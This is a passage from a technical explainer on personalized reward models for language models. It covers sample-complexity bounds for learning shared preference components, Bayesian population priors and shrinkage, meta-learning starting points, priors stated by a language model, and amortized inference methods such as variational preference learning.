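In the earlier example, thoroughness and friendliness are perpendicular directions. If half the training raters care only about thoroughness and half only about friendliness, λ is 0.5. If half point at 40° and half at 50°, the average squared strength is 0.99 along the diagonal they nearly share, but only 0.0076 along the direction in which they differ. Locating both components as well as with the first group then takes at least 66 times as many comparisons.

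Rare tastes cause the same problem. Cai and colleagues consider T − 1 tasks that all use one direction and a single task that uses another. Then λ is 1/T and the first part of the formula becomes D/m, the same as if the unusual rater's m observations were the only data. Similarly, if only 20 of the 1,000 raters in a dataset care about some quality, the dataset is only as useful as one with 20 raters for learning about that quality.

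*Personalized Alignment Revisited* proves that user diversity is necessary and sufficient for fast learning in a related setting, where a system keeps serving the same users and learns from their choices. It measures regret, the reward lost when a user's best answer isn't ranked first. If users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Otherwise, every learning method in a broad class has total regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

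The condition in that paper is weaker than full coverage, because users need to span only the directions of the components that could change which answer is best for somebody. If two candidate components always lead to the same top answer, nobody has to tell them apart. In a simulation with ten users and ten components, cumulative regret rose early and levelled off within the first 200,000 rounds. The theorems show that the need for diversity isn't just a weakness of one proof, but they assume a finite set of users and a clear gap between each user's best answer and the next, so they don't cover a new rater who has made only five comparisons.

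### From ratings to choices

A choice contains less information than a numerical rating. The Hessian weights each comparison by p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. A rating with noise variance s would be weighted by 1/s, so a choice gives at most as much information as a rating with a noise variance of 4. The equivalent variance rises to 9.5 when the reward gap is 2 and to 22 when the gap is 3. At gaps this large, the rater almost always picks the better answer, so the choice gives little information about how much better it was.

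Some methods for ratings don't work for choices. Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate V by averaging y²uuᵀ over all observations, where y is the rating, and keeping the K strongest directions of the result. This works even if every rating comes from a different person, because ratings are more extreme when u points along something people care about. If y is a choice coded as +1 or −1, y² is always 1, so the average doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

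No method can fully make up for having only one comparison per rater. Suppose half of all raters have taste θ and half have −θ. If each rater makes one comparison, every pair of answers splits evenly, whatever θ is. If each makes two, the same person's choices are correlated in a way that depends on θ. Binary choices therefore require at least two comparisons per training rater in the worst case.

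Cai and colleagues use a method that does work for choices. They average u over each training rater's comparisons. In directions the rater doesn't care about, the chosen answers are below the rejected ones as often as above them, so the differences cancel. They don't cancel in the direction of the rater's taste, so the average is a noisy estimate of the direction of θ. Cai and colleagues then stack the T averages in a table and keep its K strongest directions, as in PReF's singular value decomposition. No rater needs D comparisons, because no single rater's estimate has to be accurate on its own.

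The formula with λ holds for this method when u follows a bell curve with equal variance in all directions. For evenly spread tastes it becomes

DK/(Tm) × (1 + K/m)

The first term keeps its form, but raters who each make only a few comparisons are less useful. With K = 8, the bracket is 5 at two comparisons per rater, 3 at four, and 1.2 at 45. Cai and colleagues also prove that, once each rater makes at least about K comparisons, no method can have a better worst-case rate. The worst case is over all possible sets of components, so a particular set may be easier to learn.

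These bounds are on squared error, but papers on personalized reward models usually report held-out accuracy. A predicted choice is wrong only if the estimated gap between the two answers has the wrong sign, which happens only if the error exceeds the true gap (*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, 2026). *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) turns this into a bound on accuracy. For any threshold, the share of correctly ordered pairs is at least the share whose true gap exceeds the threshold, minus the mean squared error divided by the threshold squared.

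Suppose 90% of pairs have a gap of at least 1. A mean squared error of 0.1 then guarantees that at least 80% of pairs are in the right order. An error of 0.7 guarantees only 20%, which is less than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. But a large error doesn't always mean that pairs are in the wrong order, because the length of the estimated θ doesn't affect how it orders them. If the estimate is three times too long but otherwise right, the mean squared error is four times the mean squared gap, yet every pair is in the right order.

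### How few comparisons can a training rater make?

*Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) shows that K + 2 examples per task are enough to learn a shared representation if the number of tasks is unlimited, and that K + 1 are not. The result assumes yes-or-no labels and noise-free tasks, meaning that some V and some weights reproduce every label exactly. It holds for any distribution of the inputs.

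With K + 1 examples per rater in general position, every candidate V allows a perfect fit, so the data give no evidence against any of them. With K + 2 examples, a wrong V will leave a few raters with labels that no weights can reproduce, and the learner chooses the V for which this happens least often. The classifiers of Aliakbarpour and colleagues include an intercept, which comparisons don't need, so the same argument gives K + 1 comparisons per rater in our case.

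The number of earlier raters required grows exponentially with K. For an error rate of 10% with D = 4,096 and K = 8, the formula gives about 10¹⁹ raters, ignoring constants. The result shows what is possible in principle rather than how to collect the data.

It also doesn't reduce what the new rater has to do. Each training rater only has to provide a little information about V, because it can be combined across many raters, but only the new rater's own comparisons provide information about their particular weights. In our earlier example, with K = 2, three consistent choices still left a 37° wedge of possible directions. According to Aliakbarpour and colleagues, a new task requires about K/ε² examples, where ε is the acceptable excess error rate. For K = 8 and ε = 0.1 this is 800, again ignoring constants. If the rater is perfectly consistent, the classical requirement is nearer K/ε, or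 80.

The same paper contains a version of the two-term bound for binary labels. To reach an excess error rate of ε on the training raters, each of them must supply about

m ≈ (DK/T + K)/ε²

comparisons. This is the earlier sum, but with error under a square root, so halving the error takes four times the data. The formula applies when T is larger than K. With K or fewer raters, Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that sharing components saves nothing in the worst case, and the developer might as well learn each rater's taste separately.

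### More raters, or more comparisons from each?

In Du and colleagues' bound, T and m appear only as the product Tm. Ten raters with 1,000 comparisons each would be as good as 1,000 raters with ten each, as long as the ten cover all K directions of taste. The number of raters matters much more in other results, which don't assume this coverage.

Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for unseen raters in the linear version of PAL-A. Ignoring logarithms, the excess loss is at most about

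√((D² + DK²)/T) + √(K/n)

The second term again reflects the new rater's K weights. The first shrinks only as the number of training raters grows. For training raters' choices between new answers, Chen and colleagues find an error of about √((D² + DK + TK)/(Tm)), which also shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. The D² comes from the D × D matrix that PAL-A learns to define distance between answers. With D = 4,096, K = 8 and 1,000 training raters, the first term of the unseen-rater bound is about 130, although the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 1 would take 17 million raters. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at realistic sizes, though this doesn't mean that PAL needs 17 million raters.

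PAL's first term doesn't improve with m because the proof assumes only that raters are independent draws from a population. Du and colleagues cite an example from Maurer and colleagues in which no rate better than 1/√T is possible under that assumption alone. A taste held by one person in a thousand will probably be missing from a sample of 100 raters, and those raters can't reveal it however many comparisons they make.

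Barreto and colleagues analyse this dependence on raters for any reward model that takes the rater into account. Their Proposition 1 is about a single fixed model and how far its average loss on the training data can be from its average loss in the whole population. Let A be the variance of the loss between comparisons by the same rater, averaged over raters, and let B be the variance between raters in their average loss. With the loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the difference is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

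(1/(3T)) × [g + √(g² + 18gT(A/m + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

For large T this is close to √(2g(A/m + B)/T). As in polling, asking each person more questions gives a more accurate picture of that person, which reduces A/m, but doesn't make the sample of people more representative, so B doesn't change.

Suppose A = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 (values chosen only for illustration). With 20 raters, the bound is 0.149 if each makes 100 comparisons and 0.148 if each makes unlimited comparisons. Barreto and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed budget of Tm comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled rater, though they acknowledge that this may not be feasible.

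Proposition 2 extends the result to the model that training selects. Its loss exceeds that of the best available model by at most about twice the same expression, with g increased by the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have selected. Letting the model tell raters apart enlarges this set of candidates, which can't reduce the bound on the excess loss and may raise it, but it also lowers the best candidate's loss if the raters disagree. Without further assumptions, the upper limit that Barreto and colleagues give for the number of candidates is far too large to yield a usable figure for a language model, but the proposition is still useful for showing how the error scales.

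Barreto and colleagues' advice to collect one comparison per rater can't be taken literally for learning components. As the case of θ and −θ showed, single choices may contain no information about how people differ. The proposition bounds the error of scoring a model, which has different requirements from learning one. To apply the bound to unseen raters, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting w as part of the model. Each time the model predicts a choice, it first draws further comparisons from the same rater and fits the weights to them. A rater who counts as having made one comparison in the bound has therefore made that one plus all those used for fitting.

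The table shows both considerations for a budget of 45,000 comparisons. The third column is DK/(Tm) × (1 + K/m) from Cai and colleagues, with D = 4,096 and K = 8, and the fourth applies Proposition 1 with the same illustrative variances as before.

| Training raters | Comparisons each | Error in the components | Error from sampling raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 1 | no guarantee | 0.003 |
| 22,500 | 2 | 3.6 | 0.003 |
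| 5,625 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 450 | 0.7 | 0.042 |

The two columns are on different scales, so we can't add them. But the component error falls steeply until each rater has made a few times K comparisons, then barely changes, while the sampling error keeps rising as the number of raters falls. The third column also assumes evenly spread tastes in every row, which is less likely with 100 raters than with 5,625. So each training rater should probably supply somewhat more than K comparisons, and the rest of the budget should go to recruiting more raters.

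PReF also needs several raters to judge the same pair, because it starts with an SVD. This overlap is useful because when two people choose differently between the same two answers, the difference must come from taste or chance, not from the texts. But overlap also means that the same number of comparisons covers fewer different pairs. At 50 raters per pair, 45,000 comparisons cover only 900 different pairs, whose input differences span at most 900 of the 4,096 directions. The data contain no information about how V should treat the rest. The linear theory requires inputs that vary in every relevant direction, which favours new pairs. It doesn't require overlap, because V connects the comparisons of people who have read different texts.

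### Orders of magnitude

The original two-term bound shows roughly where data is lacking. The table applies it, with D = 4,096 and K = 8, to three combinations of sizes used in experiments on personalized reward models.

| Training raters (T) | Comparisons each (m) | New rater's comparisons (n) | Components: DK/(Tm) | Weights: K/n | Learning alone: D/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 455 |
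| 643 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 100 | 50 | 16 | 0.2 | 82 |

In these theorems, θ has a length of about 1. If the inputs also have unit variance, a model that predicts a gap of zero for every pair has an error of about 1, so an error bound well above 1 is uninformative. Sharing components looks far better than learning alone in every row only because learning alone performs so poorly.

In the top row the two terms are about equal, so more training data and more comparisons from the new rater would both help. In the other two rows the first term, which comes from the components, is larger. With 20 training raters it is about 100 times the second, and if the bound is a fair guide, another 50 comparisons from the new rater would bring almost no benefit. The two terms are equal when Tm = Dn, whatever the number of components. This requires about 37,000 training comparisons for a new rater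 with nine comparisons and about 205,000 for one with 50.

These figures are upper bounds for regression on numerical ratings, with the constants left out. They suggest, but don't prove, that the components are the bottleneck in the lower two rows. None of the rows meets Du and colleagues' condition that each training rater supplies more than D observations, and neither nine nor four comparisons meet the condition on n. For least squares with known noise, Cai and colleagues require at least 2K + 2 observations from the new task, which is 18 when K = 8.

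Some of the omissions make the table too optimistic. Choices are noisier than ratings, and by the information argument alone, this noise multiplies K/n by at least four when θ has its true scale. Four comparisons per rater is also fewer than K, so the factor 1 + K/m would raise the 13 in the middle row to 38. The tastes of only 20 raters are also unlikely to cover eight directions evenly.

This estimate may be too pessimistic, mainly because it sets D to 4,096, the number of network outputs. Those outputs don't vary independently, and if most of their variation lies in a few directions, far fewer than 4,096 numbers per component need estimating. Sun and colleagues prove that the data requirement can then fall well below DK, because it depends on the effective number of dimensions in the inputs and tastes. LoRe's inputs come from a network that already scores answers, so the directions that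 matter to people may well be among those with the most variation. For the first term to fall to 0.1, the inputs would have to behave as if they had about 32 dimensions in the middle row and 25 in the bottom row. That is possible, but it can't be determined from the theory because it depends on the particular network and on what people disagree about.

Sun and colleagues also find that when training data are scarce, a representation with fewer dimensions predicts better, because the weaker directions are mostly noise. A developer with 20 training raters might therefore do better with two or three components than with eight. This would reduce both terms of the bound, but it would leave out any taste the remaining components can't represent.

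## How can earlier raters supply a starting point for the new one?

Where the new rater's comparisons give no information, the developer can use the training raters to make a better guess than the ridge penalty's default of zero. If most of them value thoroughness, the new rater probably does too, and the developer can assume so until that rater's choices suggest otherwise. Bayesian statistics expresses such an assumption as a prior, a probability distribution assigned to the unknown weights before the rater makes any choices.

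### The population as a prior

The obvious prior is the distribution of weights among the training raters. Economists have used it for decades in mixed logit models, which are logistic choice models whose weights vary from person to person according to a distribution g(w). Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, worked out how to get from that distribution to the tastes of one person. For comparisons, Bayes' rule gives

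p(w | choices) = g(w) × σ(w·d₁) × … × σ(w·dₙ) / C

where C is the probability that a random member of the population would make these n choices. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of the rater's weights after the choices.

C usually has no closed form, so Revelt and Train use simulation. They draw many weight vectors from g, calculate how probable the observed choices are under each one, and average the vectors in proportion to those probabilities. In the lecture slides *Week 12*, Woerman interprets the posterior as the distribution of tastes among all the people who would make the same choices in the same situation.

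The developer also has to estimate g. Revelt and Train choose its mean and spread to make everyone's observed choices as probable as possible, averaging over all the weights each person might have. Fitting a separate weight vector to each training rater and measuring how the vectors scatter overstates the spread when there are few comparisons per rater, because the fitted vectors contain estimation error as well as taste. On separated data, the fitted vectors are not finite. Estimates that already include a prior understate the spread. In simulations by Revelt and Train, the individual estimates after a single choice had a standard deviation of about 0.41, while the true weights had a standard deviation of 1.

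### Shrinkage in the two-component example

Suppose the prior is normal with mean μ and a variance of 1 for each weight, independently. The most probable weights then minimize

L(w) + ½‖w − μ‖²

This is the ridge penalty with β = 1, except that it pulls toward μ instead of zero. At the minimum,

w = μ + Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ

so in any direction that the comparisons don't test, the estimate stays at the population mean.

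Suppose the training raters, on average, value thoroughness and are neutral about friendliness, so that μ = (1, 0). Given our rater's three choices, (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2), the most probable weights are about (1.11, 0.75), compared with (0.59, 0.59) for a prior centred on zero. A rater with the population's mean weights would make the first two choices with probabilities of 88% and 73%, but the third with a probability of only 27%, so the third choice accounts for most of the increase in the weight of friendliness. The arrow from the earlier example has turned from 0° to 34°, less than the 45° we would get from the choices alone. Statisticians call this pull toward the population mean shrinkage.

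The pull fades as comparisons accumulate. To see this, we need choices for which the estimate without a prior is finite, so we add the fourth choice from before, (−1, −1). The four choices together gave (0.42, 0.42). If the rater keeps repeating the same four choices, the estimates are:

| Comparisons | Prior centred on (0, 0) | Prior centred on (1, 0) | Distance between the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
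| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | (0.22, 0.22) | (0.62, 0.30) | 0.41 |
| 20 | (0.36, 0.36) | (0.47, 0.39) | 0.12 |
| 100 | (0.40, 0.40) | (0.43, 0.41) | 0.03 |

With four comparisons the choice of prior matters a lot. With 100 it hardly matters.

The more alike the training raters are, the more comparisons it takes to outweigh the prior. A normal prior adds a curvature of one divided by its variance. A comparison between two answers that differ by one point on a single component adds at most 0.25 in that component's direction, so a prior with variance 1 counts for at least four such comparisons. If the training raters' standard deviation is only 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the prior counts for at least 16. A stronger prior helps when the new rater is typical, but a rater with unusual tastes needs more comparisons to outweigh it.

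In the extreme case, a person's choices have no effect on their estimated weight. Woerman fits a mixed logit model to the heating systems chosen by 250 Californian households, one choice each. The fit finds almost no spread in the weight of installation cost, so every household gets the same estimate of −0.215, whatever it chose. This is weak evidence that households agree about cost, because one choice from each gives little information about how they differ.

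A prior can also carry information from one component to another. If S is the covariance matrix of the prior, which records how the weights vary together, the formula becomes

w = μ + S Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ

Suppose a new rater has made only one comparison, between two equally friendly answers, and picked the one that is a point less thorough. The estimated weights on thoroughness and friendliness move from (1, 0) to (0.40, 0) if the two weights are independent, but to (0.40, −0.48) if they have a correlation of 0.8 among training raters. The friendliness weight falls in the second case because raters who care less than average about thoroughness tend to care less than average about friendliness too.

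A full covariance matrix also avoids the ridge penalty's dependence on an arbitrary choice of basis. If the developer transforms the components by R, the mean and covariance of the training raters' weights change to match, so the prior still describes the same population of reward functions.

Without earlier raters, a developer can still choose a prior by convention. Shen and colleagues use a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for weights that sum to one. It gives every metric the same expected weight, which is 1/29 when there are 29 metrics. They also put a broad prior on the temperature and sample from the joint posterior to estimate the uncertainty in both the weights and the temperature. Because the Dirichlet prior doesn't favour any metric, the developer can learn which ones matter only from the new person's choices.

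### How many choices does one person need?

Revelt and Train tested their formula on simulated customers whose true weights they knew. They made 50 datasets of 300 customers, each of whom chose repeatedly among three products. Two weights were the same for everyone, and the other two came from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. They used this true distribution as the prior.

| Choices per customer | Average error in a weight |
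|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.24 |

Ten choices remove almost half the error, but halving it again takes about five times as many. Woerman cites a similar simulation in Kenneth Train's textbook, which still found a substantial gap between estimated and true weights after 50 choices. These are favourable conditions, with a perfect prior, only two unknown weights, and choices among three products, which tend to be more informative than choices between two. The error after ten comparisons should be larger for a rater with six or eight unknown weights.

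Imperfect weights can still predict choices well. Revelt and Train had survey data from 361 people, each of whom chose among four hypothetical electricity suppliers 8 to 12 times. They estimated the population distribution without each person's last choice and then predicted that choice. The population distribution alone gave the chosen supplier an average probability of 0.35, and conditioning on the person's earlier choices raised this to 0.50. Conditioning improved the prediction for 260 people and worsened it for the other 101, but the gains were about twice as large as the losses. Revelt and Train suggest that the losses arose partly because the survey made each question unlike the others. If the last question involved a trade-off that a person hadn't faced before, the earlier choices gave little information about it.

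Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) applied the same method to language models in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They fitted a mixed logit model to about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Its components are hand-chosen features such as length, tables, links and judged accuracy, and each user has 17 personal weights. They then simulated new users and learned each one's weights from 40 comparisons, using the Bayesian approach. Knowing a user's exact weights allows better answer choices than knowing the prompt alone, and the weights learned from 40 comparisons achieved 58% of that improvement.

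That figure depends on how well the model describes real differences in taste. Fradkin and colleagues treat each vote separately instead of linking votes by the same person, so they must infer the spread of tastes from the overall pattern of votes. If people differ in how much they like long answers, votes between a very long and a very short answer will be less lopsided than a single shared weight would predict. This inference relies on assumptions about the shape of the distribution, and it fails completely when half the raters have taste θ and half have −θ. The simulated users also follow the model's assumptions, which real people may not.

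### When raters form groups

A normal prior poorly describes a population that falls into distinct groups. If half the training raters have weights (2, 0) and half have (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which matches no rater. A mixture prior gives each group its own distribution and starts with a 50% chance that the new rater belongs to each. The choice (2, −1) has a probability of 98% in the first group and 12% in the second, so observing it once raises the chance that the rater belongs to the first group to 89%.

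Grouping can also mislead. Our rater's three choices are equally probable in both groups, so under a prior with exactly two types, the rater is equally likely to be (2, 0) or (0, 2). Such a prior excludes the most natural explanation, that the rater values both things equally. Allowing the weights to vary somewhat within each group makes that explanation possible.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, use a mixture prior in a tutoring system that starts with no data. Students arrive one after another, and each asks 24 questions, choosing between two answers every time. After each session, the system can use the student's choices to improve the prior for later students. Language models played all the students. Puech and colleagues measured regret, defined as how far the two displayed answers fell short of the student's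 favourite among six teaching styles. Compared with showing random pairs, their method removed 44–48% of the avoidable regret for new students on new topics. This was a little over half of what a linear model achieved when it knew each student's best weights from the start. The result doesn't isolate the value of the prior, because it also reflects how the system chose which answers to show.

### Model-agnostic meta-learning

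The Bayesian method estimates the population first and adapts to the new rater afterwards. Meta-learning trains the starting point directly for how well adaptation works from there. The best-known algorithm of this kind is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced for image recognition, regression and reinforcement learning. It works with any model that gradient descent can train. Applied to raters, with each rater as one task, it goes as follows:

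1. Choose starting weights w₀ at random.
2. Take a small batch of training raters, and split each one's comparisons into a support set and a query set.
3. For each rater, take one gradient step from w₀ on the support set, which gives adapted weights w′ = w₀ − α∇L_support(w₀), where α is the step size.
4. Measure the loss of w′ on the rater's query set.
5. Change w₀ in the direction that most reduces the sum of these query losses, and return to step 2.

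The important part is that MAML judges w₀ only by the weights it leads to. By the chain rule, one rater's contribution to the gradient in step 5 is

(I − αH) ∇L_query(w′)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the support loss at w₀. The factor in brackets accounts for the fact that moving the start also changes the step taken from it. Calculating it requires second derivatives, which makes training slower, so Finn and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that leaves them out.

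The best start for adaptation can be far from the best pooled model. Suppose there is only one weight and the losses are quadratic. Rater A's loss has a curvature of 0.9 around a best value of 2, and rater B's has a curvature of 0.1 around a best value of 0, so A's comparisons determine the weight much better than B's. A pooled fit therefore gives 1.8. One gradient step of size 1 from there brings A to 1.98 but B only to 1.62. MAML starts at 0.2, and the same step then brings A to 1.82 and B to 0.18, so both end up 0.18 from their best values. The start can be close to B's best value because A's comparisons are informative enough to move the estimate a long way in one step.

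### Meta Reward Modeling

*One Adapts to Any* applies this algorithm to reward weights under the name Meta Reward Modeling. Its inner loop starts from w₀ and takes one gradient step on a rater's support set, changing only the weights. Its outer loop calculates the loss of the adapted weights on the query set and uses it to update both w₀ and the components φ₁ to φ_K. Training therefore selects components that work well after a single step, whereas LoRe and PReF select components that work well with fully fitted weights. The outer loop also emphasizes raters with high query losses. For an unseen rater, the developer runs only the inner loop.

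In the experiments, the support set was 10% of each rater's training data and the query set was the other 90%. The experiments used only two components, and adding more made no noticeable difference. One test used PRISM, the collection of conversations with real people. The researchers removed raters with fewer than six conversations, which left 1,287. Half of these raters were used for training and half were treated as unseen, and half of each rater's data was used for testing.

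An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, gave these results for unseen raters, averaged over 20 random splits:

| Version | Held-out accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% |
| No extra emphasis on hard raters | 64.5% |
| One network instead of a weighted sum of components | 63.8% |
| No meta-learning, each rater's weights trained independently | 63.1% |

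Meta-learning made the largest difference, 1.8 percentage points. This gain is small but probably not noise, since the standard deviations across splits were between 0.4 and 0.8 points.

The table also doesn't show why meta-learning helps. The new rater's adaptation step could be well chosen, or w₀ and the components could make a better average model. Testing w₀ without adaptation would separate these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include that test. Accuracy for unseen raters rose as they supplied more comparisons, which is some evidence that adaptation contributes. Training raters scored 64.8%, almost the same as unseen raters, so being in the training data gave a rater no clear advantage.

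### In what sense is a learned start a prior?

Gradient descent that stops early hasn't had time to go far from where it began, so the estimate is a compromise between the start and the data, much as with a prior. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, make this precise. For linear regression with squared error, they show that k steps from w₀ give exactly the most probable weights under a normal prior centred on w₀. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, the variance of that prior is

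((1 − αλ)^(−k) − 1) / λ

For small steps this is roughly αk, the step size times the number of steps. Taking more or larger steps therefore has the same effect as assuming that raters differ more.

The loss for choices isn't quadratic, so the match is only approximate. Seven steps of size 0.1 from (1, 0) bring our rater's weights to (1.01, 0.78), close to the (1.11, 0.75) from the normal prior. But after 1,000 steps the weights are about (4.6, 4.6), and the starting point has almost no influence. With a true prior, the weights converge to (1.11, 0.75) and stay there however long the optimizer runs.

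Grant and colleagues also show that MAML resembles the way Revelt and Train estimate g. Both methods choose the population's parameters to make people's choices probable. Revelt and Train average over all the weights a person might have, while MAML uses a single adapted estimate. Using one estimate takes much less computation for a large network, but it ignores how uncertain that estimate is, so Grant and colleagues propose a correction based on the Hessian.

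When raters supply unequal amounts of data, a fixed prior has less influence on the estimates for raters who made more comparisons, as in the table above. In MAML, the starting point's influence depends on how the developer sets up the loss. If the loss is an average over comparisons, as Grant and colleagues write it, its curvature doesn't grow with the number of comparisons. The starting point then keeps the same share of the estimate whether the rater has made five comparisons or 500, unless the developer also increases the number of steps.

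The optimizer also affects how far the weights move from their starting point. *One Adapts to Any* reports using Adam in both loops, with an inner learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. The length of Adam's first step depends on the learning rate and hardly at all on the size of the gradient. If the optimizer starts afresh for each rater, one step changes each weight by about 0.001, however clear or numerous the rater's choices are. That step can still change predictions if training has made the component scores large, but it no longer corresponds to a normal prior, because it depends on little more than the sign of the gradient for each weight.

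### A prior stated by a language model

A new service has no earlier raters, so *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gets the prior from a language model instead. The paper tests this method on seven public datasets of real people's choices, on subjects such as travel, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 test people from each.

Since utility weights have no natural unit, the model estimates amounts of money instead, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30 francs, a minute saved is worth half a franc, so the weight of a minute is half the weight of a franc. After rescaling, these weights become the mean of a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, which the person's own choices then update. Before the first choice was observed, this prior's accuracy in predicting choices was 5 to 40 percentage points higher than that of a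 prior centred on zero.

Arcanjo and colleagues fitted population priors to surveys of different sizes and looked for the size at which these became better than the language model's prior. They compared the priors by log-loss, which is also used to train reward models and penalizes confident mistakes. By this measure, the language model's prior was worth between about 6 surveyed people, for Chinese car buyers, and 38, for beer. The result for Chinese car buyers isn't really a success, because the prior had a higher log-loss than one centred on zero and beat only surveys so small that their priors were badly overconfident. In accuracy, the language model's prior was worth about 65 people for beer and at most about 6 on every other dataset.

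Most of this value came from knowing the task rather than the individual. Leaving out the person's age, income and other details made little difference on five of the seven datasets. The exceptions were beer, where the value measured by log-loss fell from 38 people to 22, and Swiss travel, where it fell from 10 to 6.

The language model was also a poor judge of its own uncertainty. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for plausible ranges, they had to widen them about 16-fold before the prior learned from choices as fast as their standard one. This is why they fixed the spread themselves and assumed no correlations. Exchanging parts between the two kinds of prior shows what that costs. For credit cards, accuracy was:

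| Prior | No choices yet | After 11 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's mean, standard spread | 62.7% | 70.9% |
| Language model's mean, population covariance | 63.7% | 77.5% |
| Population mean and covariance | 74.1% | 77.9% |

At the start, nearly all of the population prior's advantage comes from its mean. After 11 choices, the mean hardly matters, and most of the advantage comes from the covariance, which describes how tastes vary and which tastes go together. A developer who asks each person for five or ten comparisons therefore has good reason to estimate the covariance from earlier raters, even if a language model supplies the mean.

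Data from a few dozen people can provide a better prior than a language model's general knowledge, which is consistent with the counts in the previous section. With eight components, the mean and covariance of the weights consist of 44 numbers, whereas the components themselves require about 33,000 when D is 4,096. Any set of training raters large enough to learn the components should therefore be large enough to estimate a useful prior. Language models are also hard to use with learned components, which have no names and an arbitrary basis, so one can't meaningfully ask a model how much a person values component 3. Language models are better suited to hand-chosen components, such as the evaluation metrics that Shen and colleagues use.

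## Can a trained network infer the weights without fitting them?

The methods described so far mostly run an optimizer or a simulation on each new rater's comparisons. Amortized inference moves this work into training. The developer trains a network that takes a set of comparisons and returns an estimate of the rater, then runs it once for each new rater. The word "amortized" comes from accounting, because the computation used in training is spread over all later raters.

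The simplest version of the idea doesn't even need a network. We could add up a rater's difference vectors and multiply the sum by a fixed number, chosen once so that the results come close to fitted weights for many raters. With 0.25 as that number, the rule does fairly well on the four sets of choices from earlier:

| Difference vectors so far | Fitted weights, ridge penalty of 1 | A quarter of the sum |
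|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (0.47, −0.24) | (0.50, −0.25) |
| (2, −1), (1, 1) | (0.72, 0.10) | (0.75, 0) |
| (2, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 2) | (0.59, 0.59) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (2, −1), (1, 1), (1, −2) | (0.83, −0.22) | (1.00, −0.50) |

The bottom row is the worst case, because fitting multiplies the three vectors by 0.13, 0.35 and 0.22, while the rule multiplies each by 0.25. The fitted multipliers differ because a choice counts for less if the weights already make it probable. A network that receives the whole set can learn to adjust the multipliers. It also learns which tastes are common from training on many raters, so it needs no separate prior. But it applies the same learned function to every rater and doesn't check the result against that rater's choices. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortization gap.

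### Variational preference learning

The first influential method of this kind for reward models is variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* and tested on simulated robots as well as language models. In the language-model version, an estimate takes four steps:

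1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected answer into one vector per comparison.
3. A self-attention layer, which forms weighted averages of its inputs, merges these vectors and gives the mean and variance of a normal distribution over a latent vector z.
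4. A reward network takes the embedding of a new answer together with a draw of z, and returns the reward.

The first three steps make up the encoder. The vector z plays the same role as the reward weights w, but the reward isn't linear in z, so the reward network can represent differences between people that no weighted sum of a few components could. However, fitting z by optimization would no longer be a convex problem.

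The encoder's output approximates the posterior from the previous section, the distribution of a rater's tastes given their choices. Calculating it exactly would require averaging over every possible z. VPL instead trains the encoder and the reward network together to maximize a lower bound on the log-probability of the choices:

E[log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z))] − β · KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

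The first term is the usual log-probability of a choice, averaged over draws of z. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution, p is a fixed prior (a standard normal distribution), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. This term discourages the encoder from giving each training rater a private code that would mean nothing for anyone else. β sets its strength. (Strictly, the expression is a lower bound when β is 1, but in practice developers tune β.)

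For each comparison the model must predict, Poddar and colleagues draw a few others by the same rater and give them to the encoder as input. With larger datasets, they found it essential to repeat each training comparison four or eight times with different inputs, so that the encoder can't rely on one set.

In the language experiments based on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored answers, the encoder's inputs come from a fixed pool of 100 comparisons for one model and 16 for another. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey from which each person answers two to eight questions. With a pool this small, an encoder could learn what each survey answer implies without learning to interpret new texts. Fitted weights don't have this problem, because a difference vector can come from any comparison that the components can score. Poddar and colleagues say they would like to relax the assumption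 of a fixed pool.

With a quarter of a rater's choices flipped at test time, VPL still predicted better than a pooled reward model. With half flipped, which removes all information about the rater, it did about as well as the pooled model. This is how it should behave, since an encoder with no information about a rater should return something like the average rater.

Comparisons don't fix the scale of the rewards, so different values of z produced rewards of vastly different sizes. This made it hard to train one robot controller for everybody. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each option's reward with the average probability that it would beat others from the dataset, which is between 0 and 1 for every rater.

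### Posterior collapse

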